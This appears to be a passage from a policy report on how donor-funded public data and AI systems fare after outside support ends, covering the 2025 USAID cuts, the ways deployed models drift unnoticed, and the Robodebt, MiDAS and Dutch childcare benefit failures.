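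The Asian Development Bank's *Information Technology Development Project* lists an inadequate financial and business plan among the reasons that IT projects do not last, along with a lack of trained staff, ownership and support from public leaders. In *Lessons Learned from World Bank Education Management Information System Operations*, Abdul-Hamid, Saraogi and Mintz found that the World Bank's education data systems from 1998 to 2014 fell short of expectations, and that ineffective use was a common fault. Nzuza and Siebörger (2025) reviewed 20 articles on IT for economic development in *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects*, and list local capacity-building and plans for sustainability among the factors behind success. These conclusions are plausible and consistent, but they rest largely on judgements made in hindsight. None of these reviews compares similar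 systems that differed mainly in how their outside support ended.

### The US aid cuts of 2025

The US aid cuts of early 2025 provided something closer to a test. The new administration froze foreign aid and then cancelled most of the programmes of USAID, the government's aid agency. Many systems in many countries lost their support within weeks because of a decision in Washington, not because they had performed badly. The cuts were much harsher than a planned handover, since there was no time to transfer accounts or train successors. They show which systems could run without the donor at almost no notice.

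The US HIV programme, PEPFAR, kept its results in a database named DATIM. Staff in more than 50 countries used it to report how many people PEPFAR's clinics had tested and treated. In April 2025, DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* reported that DATIM had "effectively been turned off overnight" and that local staff who collected and analysed data for USAID programmes had lost their jobs or were on forced leave.

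The same article reports that national systems seemed to fare better. DHIS2 is free, open-source software for collecting health statistics, and health ministries in more than 90 countries use it, 75 of them at national scale. A centre at the University of Oslo develops it and coordinates HISP, a network of 23 local groups that help ministries set up and run their systems. When the cuts came, the centre informally surveyed these groups. Their replies suggested that all the national systems were still online and run by local staff, while many project-specific systems had shut down.

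DATIM used the same software, so it was not the weaker technology. MEASURE Evaluation, a US-funded project that helped to run DATIM, described it as an adapted version of DHIS2. The University of Oslo was among the organisations that developed DATIM. The system also had support. MEASURE Evaluation managed a helpdesk for it and reported that the number of users had more than doubled since 2016, while requests for help had fallen to about a tenth.

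The software therefore cannot be the reason DATIM went offline while the national systems stayed on. The more likely reason is control. The US government owned DATIM, paid for it and could close it, whereas the national systems belonged to health ministries that needed them for their own work. But the systems also had different purposes, which weakens the comparison. Ministries have to count malaria cases regardless of US politics. DATIM existed to report to an American programme, so its owner had less reason to keep it running once the programme stopped.

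After DATIM shut down, the US State Department still collected the programme's results for 2025 but did not officially release them, and a lawsuit under freedom of information law followed, according to the Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs*. PEPFAR's public data platform went offline for a time in early 2025 and came back incomplete, according to KFF's *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*. The owner therefore still decided who saw the figures, as well as whether the system ran.

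Without a working database, outsiders had to estimate how many patients had lost HIV services instead of counting them. The Center for Global Development's *PEPFAR's Missing Data* used cancelled contracts to estimate that in one country, nearly one in four patients nationally and three in five in the districts that USAID supported might have lost services. It stressed that these were potential risks, not confirmed facts.

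The 2025 figures that emerged, which may be drafts, suggest that monitoring of treatment declined more than treatment itself. PEPFAR supported 20.5 million people on HIV drugs, down about 0.5% from 20.6 million in 2024. But the number of patients with a recorded viral load, the blood test that shows whether the drugs are working, fell almost 10%, from 16.8 million to 15.2 million. Some patients may have missed the test, and some clinics may have failed to record it. Treatment may also have been interrupted for long periods during the year, despite the small change in the number of people on HIV drugs. Even so, the child-health app in the Amazon showed a similar pattern.

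### Were the national systems really unharmed?

The survey behind the positive finding came from the network that supports DHIS2. Its local groups reported on systems they had helped to build, and the article used the result to argue for more investment in such systems. The Oslo centre disclosed that global health funders pay for most of its work. The finding may still be true, since the groups were well placed to know whether a server was running. But the centre did not publish its questions or say how many replies it received.

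A February 2025 survey by the Health Data Collaborative, a partnership of health organisations, found much worse results. It received 79 responses from 37 countries. Only 33.3% of the systems reported were still fully operational, and the cuts had disrupted data management and reporting in 69.7%. The DHIS2 article points out that 90% of the respondents were outside government, which makes the survey a poor guide to national systems. The objection is fair, because charities and contractors had just lost their funding and would have reported mainly on the project systems that HISP also found had shut down. Both results could be true, since each survey asked the people closest to one kind of system.

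Kenya's experience seems to conflict with the claim that every national system stayed online. The DHIS2 article itself reports that the health ministry suddenly lost access to the national medical records system in March. allAfrica's *Kenya to Repatriate Health Data After Trump-Era USAID Cuts* describes a wider loss. Officials reported that they had lost access to data for tracking HIV, malaria, maternal health and immunisation, and UNAIDS, the United Nations HIV agency, confirmed a disruption to the Kenya Health Information System, the country's national DHIS2 system. The server may have been running while officials could not get into it, which would make the claim accurate even though the system was of little use to them.

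Powell and Badiee (2026) report in *A Year After USAID* that Kenya and Zambia temporarily lost access to critical health data systems. They also report that Ethiopia's livestock information systems and some monitoring of diseases that spread from animals to people were suspended.

Kenya's experience helps define "ownership" more precisely. The systems served the ministry and held Kenyan patients' records, but USAID had supported building them and hosting them on servers in the United States.

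| System | Who controlled and paid for it | What happened in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DATIM | The US government | It went off almost at once. |
| Kenya's health data systems | The ministry used them, with USAID support for hosting on US servers | Officials lost access from March, and later regained it. |
| Sri Lanka's maternal and child health systems | The national government, which funds them fully | A health ministry official reported that staff continued to rely on them. |
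| Other national DHIS2 systems | Health ministries, with differing amounts of foreign money | HISP's groups reported them online, some with disruptions. |

These four cases prove little, especially since the software's developers wrote the article that quotes the Sri Lankan official. But they fit the view that legal ownership is not enough if someone else holds the hosting contract. For the benefit office, the test would be whether it could still log in, pay the bill and move its data if the charity's email addresses stopped working tomorrow.

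Moving donor-funded systems to local servers also carries risks. In May 2025 Kenya's health minister announced plans to move the systems to local infrastructure, but allAfrica reported that the ministry lacked the technical capacity and money to replace the donor's systems quickly. Powell and Badiee warn that a shift to locally owned systems can raise costs and reduce capacity. An agency that hosts its own system has to install security updates and make backups, and an unmaintained server in a ministry could be less safe than one abroad.

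Some systems lost staff even where the servers stayed up. HISP found that in some countries US agencies had paid for the entire core DHIS2 team, which was now on forced leave. In some places, staff had stopped collecting tuberculosis data because US project money had paid them. Such a system can stay online for months while its data get worse. The DHIS2 article acknowledges that long funding gaps make it harder to add new tasks to a system, such as recording a new vaccine, or to fix security flaws. The survey took place about two months after the cuts began, too early to catch much of this. In Ondo State, a survey two months after the project ended might have found many of the satellite links still working.

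The pressure seems to have continued. According to Powell and Badiee, more than two-thirds of national statistical offices reported funding cuts since January 2025, and 73% reported harm to the data that track the United Nations' development goals. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which many countries use to check their own health figures, were funded mainly by USAID and lost their contract. Private donors then provided money for up to three more years. These household surveys matter to a health ministry with an AI tool because they are one of the few sources of information about people who never reach a clinic.

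AI tools may not be as resilient as national DHIS2 systems. Most of the DHIS2 systems collect totals, such as the number of measles cases at each clinic in a month, and a clinic without a computer can send its totals on paper. HISP's staff regard such systems as cheaper to scale and maintain than ones that deal with individual patients. The DHIS2 systems have also had more than a decade of help from local support groups, and few AI tools have such support yet. A tool like Penda's AI Consult, which deals with individual patients, is more like the medical records system that Kenya's ministry lost than a monthly count of measles cases.

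### How an AI system differs from a database

When DATIM went offline, its users knew the same day, and health workers in Ondo could not miss the loss of their connection. These failures did damage, but people could see them, work around them, and count them afterwards.

An AI system can stop in the same way, but it can also keep running and give wrong answers that look the same on screen as right ones. Databases can also contain errors, since a clerk can enter a wrong number and a register can go out of date. But when tuberculosis staff stop sending reports, the national database has a blank where the figure should be, whereas the benefit office's system may keep making recommendations after its employment records stop arriving.

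Heeks's categories do not quite cover a system that people keep using without checking its accuracy. In a sustainability failure, people eventually abandon the system, and the 2025 surveys recorded whether systems were still operating. Suppose that, three years after the engineers left, the benefit office's caseworkers still open the system every morning and follow most of its recommendations, but nobody has compared its income estimates with real incomes since the handover. By either standard the system has survived, even if its estimates are no longer accurate.

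## How can an AI system go wrong without anyone noticing?

An AI system can begin to make wrong decisions without any fault in its software. Suppose the benefit office pays the allowance to households with a monthly income below 100 currency units, a figure the charity's engineers entered in the settings before the launch. Prices then rise 8% a year, and nobody raises the cut-off. After four years, 100 units buy what about 73.5 units bought at the launch (100 ÷ 1.08⁴ ≈ 73.5).

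The table follows a household whose income exactly keeps pace with prices, so it becomes neither richer nor poorer.

| Years after launch | Household's income in current money | Cut-off at launch prices | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | Payment |
| 1 | 86.4 | 92.6 | Payment |
| 2 | 93.3 | 85.7 | Payment |
| 3 | 100.8 | 79.4 | Refusal |
| 4 | 108.8 | 73.5 | Refusal |

By the fourth year, the system refuses households with real incomes between 73.5 and 100, all of which would have qualified at launch. The office's routine figures could still look normal. The system runs all day and responds within two seconds. Complaints may not rise, because the refusal letter correctly explains that the household's income is above the limit. A caseworker who visited applicants to check the system's income estimates would find them accurate. Refusals would increase slowly, but nominal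 incomes in the district have also risen by about a third, so a manager might conclude that fewer families are poor.

Anyone who thinks to check a price index can find this error. Most other kinds of drift are harder to find because there is no published figure to compare the system's answers with.

### Changes in the people served and in their circumstances

A system that learns from past cases is most reliable for people whose cases resemble them. Suppose the benefit system learned from settled farming families, and a drought then brings herding families into the district. Their wealth is in animals, which the form does not ask about. The system still gets 10% of the farmers' cases wrong, but it gets 40% of the herders' cases wrong. If herders make up a tenth of applicants, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 13%, so an office that tracks only that rate could easily miss the change.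 Engineers call such a change in the mix of cases *data drift*.

Records also go out of date for people who have lived in the district all along. A household register may still list two working sons who have moved away. SAVE, a US government database of citizenship records, is not an AI system but has the same problem. A child who arrives as a permanent resident may later become a citizen automatically through a parent. The Washington Times (2026) reports that SAVE can still list the child as a permanent resident if the family never updates the record. Officials have checked about 60 million voter names against the database since April 2025.

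In another form, often called *concept drift*, the records are accurate but no longer mean what they used to. Many poorer countries select families for benefits with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from observable facts such as its size, housing and assets. Families who lose their income usually keep their home and belongings for a while, so the formula can miss a sudden fall in living standards.

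The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, by Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, measured how large this error can be. They trained four kinds of model, from simple regression to deep learning, on one household survey and used them to estimate poverty in a later one. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the COVID-19 lockdowns, but models that relied on slow-changing facts such as housing and assets predicted a fall. In Afghanistan, it rose from 38.3% to 54.5% between 2011/12 and 2016/17, but these models gave figures between 34% and 43%. The more complex models did no better than the simple ones. With information that changes quickly, such as whether the family had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, simple regression came within about a percentage point of the true rate in both countries.

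The same models worked well in Rwanda between 2005/6 and 2010/11, without the extra questions. The economy was growing, and housing and assets improved along with incomes. So a formula may stay accurate through years of growth and fail in the first bad year, when more families need help. These models estimated national poverty rates rather than individual families' eligibility, but a proxy means test uses the same sort of facts and would probably miss the newly poor for the same reason.

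An AI system can go wrong unnoticed even if it did well in earlier tests. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a contest in which entrants could check their models against data from 2015 to 2018 before predicting poverty in 2022. Many of the predictions implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. Some models that had ranked near the top on the earlier data ranked far down the list for 2022.

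### Broken data feeds

Suppose the ministry that sends employment records renames a column from "monthly wage" to "gross wage". The benefit system looks for the old name and finds nothing. Its response depends on a choice a programmer made years ago. The software may stop with an error message, which is the best outcome because someone then has to fix it. It may treat the blank as zero, which again makes every applicant look poor. Or it may fill the gap with the average wage, a common way of handling occasional missing values.

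The average is the hardest of these to spot. A labourer on 60 units and a shopkeeper on 200 now both appear to earn, say, 110. Other facts on the form still separate applicants to some extent, so the system still recommends a mix of payments and refusals. Refusals may stay close to 120 a month, but many of them now go to the wrong families.

Data can go missing even when every connection works. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds, but more and more of the expected information was missing when the systems made their predictions, including recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished forms. For example, if nurses start entering blood pressure at the end of a shift, the system makes its noon prediction without it, even though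 the record looks complete by evening.

Missing and late data were more closely associated with worse predictions than changes in the patients were. In the two acute care systems, missing data had a clear statistical association with the loss of accuracy, while changes in patient demographics had almost none. This does not prove that the gaps caused the errors, and Kopanitsa warns against concluding that changes in patients are irrelevant. But the results suggest that a system's predictions could get worse after an agency introduces a new form or changes staff shifts, even if the people it serves stay the same.

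A change in the format of a language model's answers can break the feed to the software that uses them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some returned an empty record where an older version had filled one in, and another wrapped its answers in an extra layer of labels. A person could still read an answer with extra labels, but payment software that looks for it in a fixed place might find a blank.

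### Models that change at the provider

An agency that uses a large language model usually rents it from a provider. The agency's software sends each request over the internet to a named model, and the provider decides which model runs under that name. The provider may retire the model, point the name at a newer one, or keep the model but change the safety filters or settings around it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use that term for changes that affect users but are not publicly disclosed.

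A review of nine AI providers' public documents and services found that all nine offered dated or numbered versions of their models, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it moved users through several versions of the model. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety tests.

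*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows that a model's test results can change over a year even when its name and the prompts stay the same. In September 2025, Facchini asked four hosted models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. A year later, only one of them, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, could be retested under the same name and conditions. Its pattern of favouritism had changed by more than chance would explain. The advantage for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared.

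None of these individual changes passed the strictest statistical test, so the evidence for each is weaker than the evidence for an overall change. Facchini also cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it ran, and the 2025 logs did not record which model had answered. For an agency, the cause matters less than the fact that the previous year's test no longer described the system's answers.

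A replacement model can also show the same bias in a different way. DeepSeek's older model gave graduates of elite universities much larger sums than other founders. Its successor gave them only slightly larger sums, but their advantage in funding rate rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only grant sizes would have thought the bias had mostly gone.

Models were often stable over shorter periods. When Facchini repeated the tests after five weeks, three of six models showed no clear change, one had clearly changed, and another may have changed. Google had redirected requests for the sixth to its successor. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, customers got three months' notice, less than the provider's policy promised. If the provider emails that notice to an engineer who has left,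 the office may get no warning.

Other tests have also given mixed results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) compared its October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with another group's from August, using a test that scored harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the balance had reversed. The two groups may have run the test differently, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes a real change in ChatGPT-5 more likely.

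By contrast, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a probable model switch that had little effect. On six of 29 days, the chatbot Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data and wrote differently, but its scores for presidents' actions hardly changed. A user could have noticed the switch only by asking the model about itself.

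Overall scores can hide changes in a model's behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved while a related component, and the model's version name, stayed the same. But a single changed answer doesn't prove that a model has changed, because the same version can give different answers to the same question. In a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted themselves in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

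Even an openly announced upgrade can disrupt a working tool. In *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026), developers found that instructions that had worked with GPT-4o failed or needed adjustment with GPT-5. They recommend staying with one date-stamped version of the model where possible.

But a model that never changes goes out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested language models on 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. GPT-4o gave the outdated answer to 39% of them, and two other models from 2024 and early 2025 did so for 39% and 32%. Newer models may know more recent evidence, but they too will eventually go out of date if they stay unchanged. Including up-to-date guidelines in the tool's instructions, as at Penda, can partly make up for this.

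### Staff who stop overriding, and decisions that become data

The caseworker who makes the final decision is supposed to catch the system's errors. At first, a careful caseworker reads each file before accepting a recommendation. Most recommendations are right, and each override means extra work, such as writing down a reason. After a year of finding few errors, the caseworker may open only the files that look odd, and later may stop opening them at all.

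Suppose the office's staff overrode 24 of 400 recommendations a month in the first year and now override four. The system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. If the office treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, its reported accuracy will rise from 94% to 99% in either case. If staff have stopped checking, new errors would reach families, and the override figures would not reveal them.

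There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens. Kopanitsa could compare staff's responses to alerts with the loss of accuracy for two of the hospital systems, and found no clear association. This suggests that staff behaviour gave little warning that the predictions were getting worse. At one of the NIST workshops, a participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in how people behave as they get used to a system. Rao and colleagues list feedback between people and AI systems as a research gap.

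Feedback occurs when the system's decisions shape the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. For example, a hospital tool warns that a patient is likely to deteriorate, the nurses act, and the patient recovers. In the records, the warning looks like a false alarm. If engineers retrain the tool on those records, it may learn that the patient's symptoms are harmless and stop warning about them. Drift may get worse as clinicians adapt to a tool's output, according to *Beyond P-Values* (2026).

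In the benefit office, a feedback loop can make a wrong pattern look well established. The system wrongly refuses fruit pickers, and fewer of them apply as they hear about the refusals. If the provider later retrains the system on the office's past decisions, those decisions will include many refusals of fruit pickers and few approvals. The new version may then refuse fruit pickers more consistently than the old one did, and its decisions will closely match the office's records.

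### Why ordinary accuracy checks fail

An accuracy check compares the system's answers with confirmed outcomes, so it has to wait until those outcomes are known. In Kopanitsa's study, staff could learn within one to three days whether a patient had needed intensive care. Sepsis took up to two weeks to confirm, and some diagnoses in outpatient clinics took up to eight weeks. A clinic that checks accuracy by diagnosis could therefore use a faulty system for two months before seeing any evidence of the fault, and for longer if it needs several months of cases to rule out chance.

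Late evidence is still easier to handle than evidence that covers only some kinds of error. Agencies usually investigate the people a system flags, and seldom hear again from the people it wrongly turns away. In the benefit office, 280 of the 400 monthly applicants receive the allowance. Suppose the system also flags 40 of these households each month as suspicious. An inspector visits all 40 and finds ten with incomes above the limit. Meanwhile, the error with seasonal wages leads the system to wrongly refuse 16 families. Two appeal and win, and the other 14 give up.

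| In one year | What the office's records show | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to households above the limit | 120 | At least 120, since nobody visits the households that the system does not flag |
| Wrongful refusals | 24 | 192 |

According to the records, overpayments outnumber wrongful refusals by five to one. A manager who trusts the records would ask for a stricter system, and a provider that retrained the system on these confirmed errors would probably supply one. This would make the problem worse, even though the office had measured carefully. More inspections of the same kind would not help, because visits to paid households cannot uncover wrongful refusals.

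Official accuracy rates can have the same limitation. According to The Washington Times, the rate that the US immigration agency reported to Congress for SAVE covers the manual checks it makes after the database flags someone. That rate may be accurate for those checks, but it cannot show how many noncitizens the database fails to flag.

Technical monitoring does not fill the gap either. Tools that track only error messages and response times cannot detect drift, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies. The guide describes the danger as a system that is slightly wrong, consistently, across a large number of cases. When a system misreads a wage, it reports no error and takes no longer than when it reads the wage correctly.

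### How fast do deployed systems lose accuracy?

Researchers usually measure two kinds of accuracy. The first is how well a system ranks people by risk. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the system gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who later has the problem than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The second is calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a system gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should have the problem. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low.

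Kopanitsa's four unchanged systems got worse on both measures. Each cell shows the result in testing before launch, then in the first six months of use, then after that.

| What the system predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
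| Poor outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The intensive-care and sepsis systems' calibration worsened within six months, while their ranking ability hardly changed. This matters where staff act on a fixed threshold, such as a 20% risk, because poor calibration changes how many patients cross it. The scan system's ranking ability, by contrast, fell early. The diagnostic system lost little ranking ability in up to two years.

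Results from before a launch can overstate how well a system performs, which could explain some of the first drop but not the further decline after six months. The system's own warnings may explain some of that decline, because when a warning saves a patient, the prediction is counted as wrong. The study comes from a single organisation, so its figures may not apply elsewhere.

Calibration also deteriorated more than ranking in a public-health model that predicts severe tooth loss. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports that researchers built the model on 2016 data from a US health survey and applied it unchanged to later years. By 2024, its ranking score had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, so it still identified the people at highest risk almost as well as before, but it predicted about 27% more cases than the survey found. A health department that used those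 predictions to plan dental services would have planned too many.

Maintenance does not always restore a system's lost performance. *Emerging algorithmic bias* follows three models from 2014 to 2023 that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. Accuracy and calibration declined in all three. Researchers adjusted each model two to six times over the decade. The readmission model recovered fully, but the death and pneumonia models regained only stable calibration, not their earlier accuracy.

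Several recent studies found only small losses in performance. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that a model for predicting deaths after surgery performed modestly worse when a hospital put it into live use, although the patients differed somewhat from those in the original data. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares a model retrained every week with one never retrained, in a simulation of children's emergency admissions over several years. Without retraining, the average squared error of the predictions rose only from 0.113 to 0.123, though calibration suffered more.

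*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care deaths in Poland from 2010 to 2020, offers one reason why a model can keep working over time. Many risk factors became more or less important during that period, but the changes partly cancelled each other out. The model ranked patients as well as before, and only its overall level of risk had shifted. Engineers can correct such a shift by adjusting one number, without rebuilding the model.

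For benefits, the best measurements concern proxy means tests. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used ten years of national surveys from four African countries. Even with fresh data, the rates at which the tests wrongly included and wrongly excluded households averaged 42.4%. These rates rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. A six-country version by Aiken and colleagues found that accuracy declined at a similar rate, by 1.5 to 1.9 points a year. Five years without an update would therefore add about 8.5 points of error, which is serious but much smaller than the error present at the start.

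Most of the decline came from out-of-date facts about households, which contributed about three times as much as changes in how those facts relate to poverty. Retraining the formula alone would leave most of the problem in place, so someone would also have to survey the families again.

Even a small yearly loss of accuracy can change which method is best. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) compared a proxy means test in Burkina Faso with letting communities decide who counted as poor. The test was 14% more accurate at the start. Both methods became less accurate over time, but the test declined faster, and after one year the communities' choices were more accurate, according to *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022).

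Aiken and colleagues calculate that most programmes should update both the household data and the formula every one to three years, but programmes tend to do so every five to eight. If the implementing team stays for two years, the first update could easily fall due after it has left.

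## Who discovered the errors in automated welfare systems, and how long did it take?

Between 2013 and 2020, automated systems in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands led governments to demand money from many thousands of people who owed little or nothing. Inquiries, auditors and courts later established much of what officials had known and when. No such record seems to exist for an AI system whose implementing team has left, so these cases are the best available evidence on how long an error in a public service can last after someone first points it out.

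### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. Robodebt instead took a person's annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains.

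A fruit picker might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in total, then lose the job and live on benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging gives $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 for every fortnight, so the picker seems to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the system calculates an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in all, although the picker owes nothing. Averaging would have been accurate for someone with the same job and wage all year.

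The picker then had to explain the difference. If the picker gave no explanation, or an insufficient one, the estimate became a debt, and the government could take the money from later benefits, a tax refund or a bank account. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge Jonathan Beach puts the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people (all Robodebt figures here are in Australian dollars). The government collected about $751 million of this from some 381,000 of them. Beach also writes of many documented deaths connected to these debts.

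The method appealed to the department because it saved staff time. Under the old process, staff checked suspicious cases with the person or the employer, and used averaging only as a last resort. They could review about 30,000 of the riskiest cases a year, but the comparison with tax records flagged about 260,000 people for 2013/14 alone. Robodebt shifted most of the checking from staff to the people who received the demands.

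Officials knew of the problem before the scheme began. In July 2014 one of the department's lawyers raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. A manager replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Staff concluded that reviews and appeals would deal with any inaccurate debts.

The clearest warning came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. An official there asked for advice on the plan on 31 October 2014. A week later, a colleague in the policy branch answered that averaging "does not accord with legislation", that it could produce wrong debts, and that nobody could defend such decisions in a tribunal or court. In December, a departmental lawyer agreed that the debts might not be consistent with the law. That month, the Department of Human Services also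 had its own estimate that averaging made debts about 13% larger.

These concerns reached ministers in February 2015, in a document that said the plan would need a change in the law. But the version that went to a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and said the plan needed no legislation. The committee approved the plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled officers at Social Services while the departments were preparing the proposal.

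The public learned of the errors from the people who received the demands. In *Royal commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023), the member of parliament Andrew Wilkie recalls raising the alarm in 2016 after hearing from distressed constituents. By the end of that year, critics were also questioning whether averaging was legal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April that it was operating lawfully.

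The Ombudsman had reached that conclusion without a true account of the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities and considered the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal case against either official. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

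Robodebt continued for another two and a half years. In June 2017 a Senate committee recommended that the government put it on hold, and in February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, according to a timeline by Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. Meanwhile, tribunal members had rejected averaging in many individual cases. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the process were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which APRA, Australia's financial regulator, summarises the inquiry that followed.

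Compensation is still under way. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about $112 million under a first class-action settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved another $475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Most can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will have waited more than a decade. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, while the budget package that contained it was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

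### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency hired contractors to replace a 30-year-old computer system (Open Minds' 2017 *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* describes the contract). The agency launched the new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. MiDAS collected employers' taxes, paid benefits, and could decide that a claimant had committed fraud.

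The system compared people's claims with other records, such as employers' wage reports, and sent them questions about any discrepancies. If it received no satisfactory answer, it could issue a finding of fraud and a penalty without a staff member reading the case. Claimants alleged in a later lawsuit that it also spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, the same mistake as in Robodebt.

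Many people did not know that the agency had sent them questions. The messages went to online accounts, often six months or more after the events they concerned, according to *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* by the Michigan AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. People who had found a job and stopped claiming benefits had little reason to check those accounts. State auditors also found that the agency had not properly notified people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

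The warning signs were in the agency's own appeals. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). It had begun to rise in June 2013, before MiDAS launched, so the system cannot explain all of it. The rulings were a clearer sign, because judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people challenged, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

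People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so an 8% success rate does not prove that 92% of all the findings were wrong. But when the agency later reviewed findings that the computer had made alone, it found that 93% were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). This makes it unlikely that the judges had seen an unusual selection of cases. Each dismissal corrected one error but did not change the program. An attorney told FOX 17 of travelling to hearings, with claimants who had taken time off work, only for the case to be dismissed.

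Claimants, their lawyers and local reporters made the problem public. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) refers to a year of the station's reports about innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The auditors published their two critical reports on MiDAS in February and April 2016, after the most harmful part of the failure had ended.

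MiDAS wrongly accused at least 20,000 people. The total is probably higher, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 50,000 cases involving 40,000 people. Staff had some part in the decision in roughly 28,000 of those cases, but the agency evidently did not think their involvement was enough to make the result reliable. The state later refunded about $21 million, and in October 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

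### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a model to give applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes the model as self-learning, meaning it adjusted its scoring based on past cases. The staff received no explanation for a high score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's risk indicators had been whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

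Most of the harm came from what the authority did after a high score led to an investigation. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost. If a parent had received €10,000 in benefit and could not prove a payment of €300, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Staff also labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans. The model accounts for only some of the victims, since the authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

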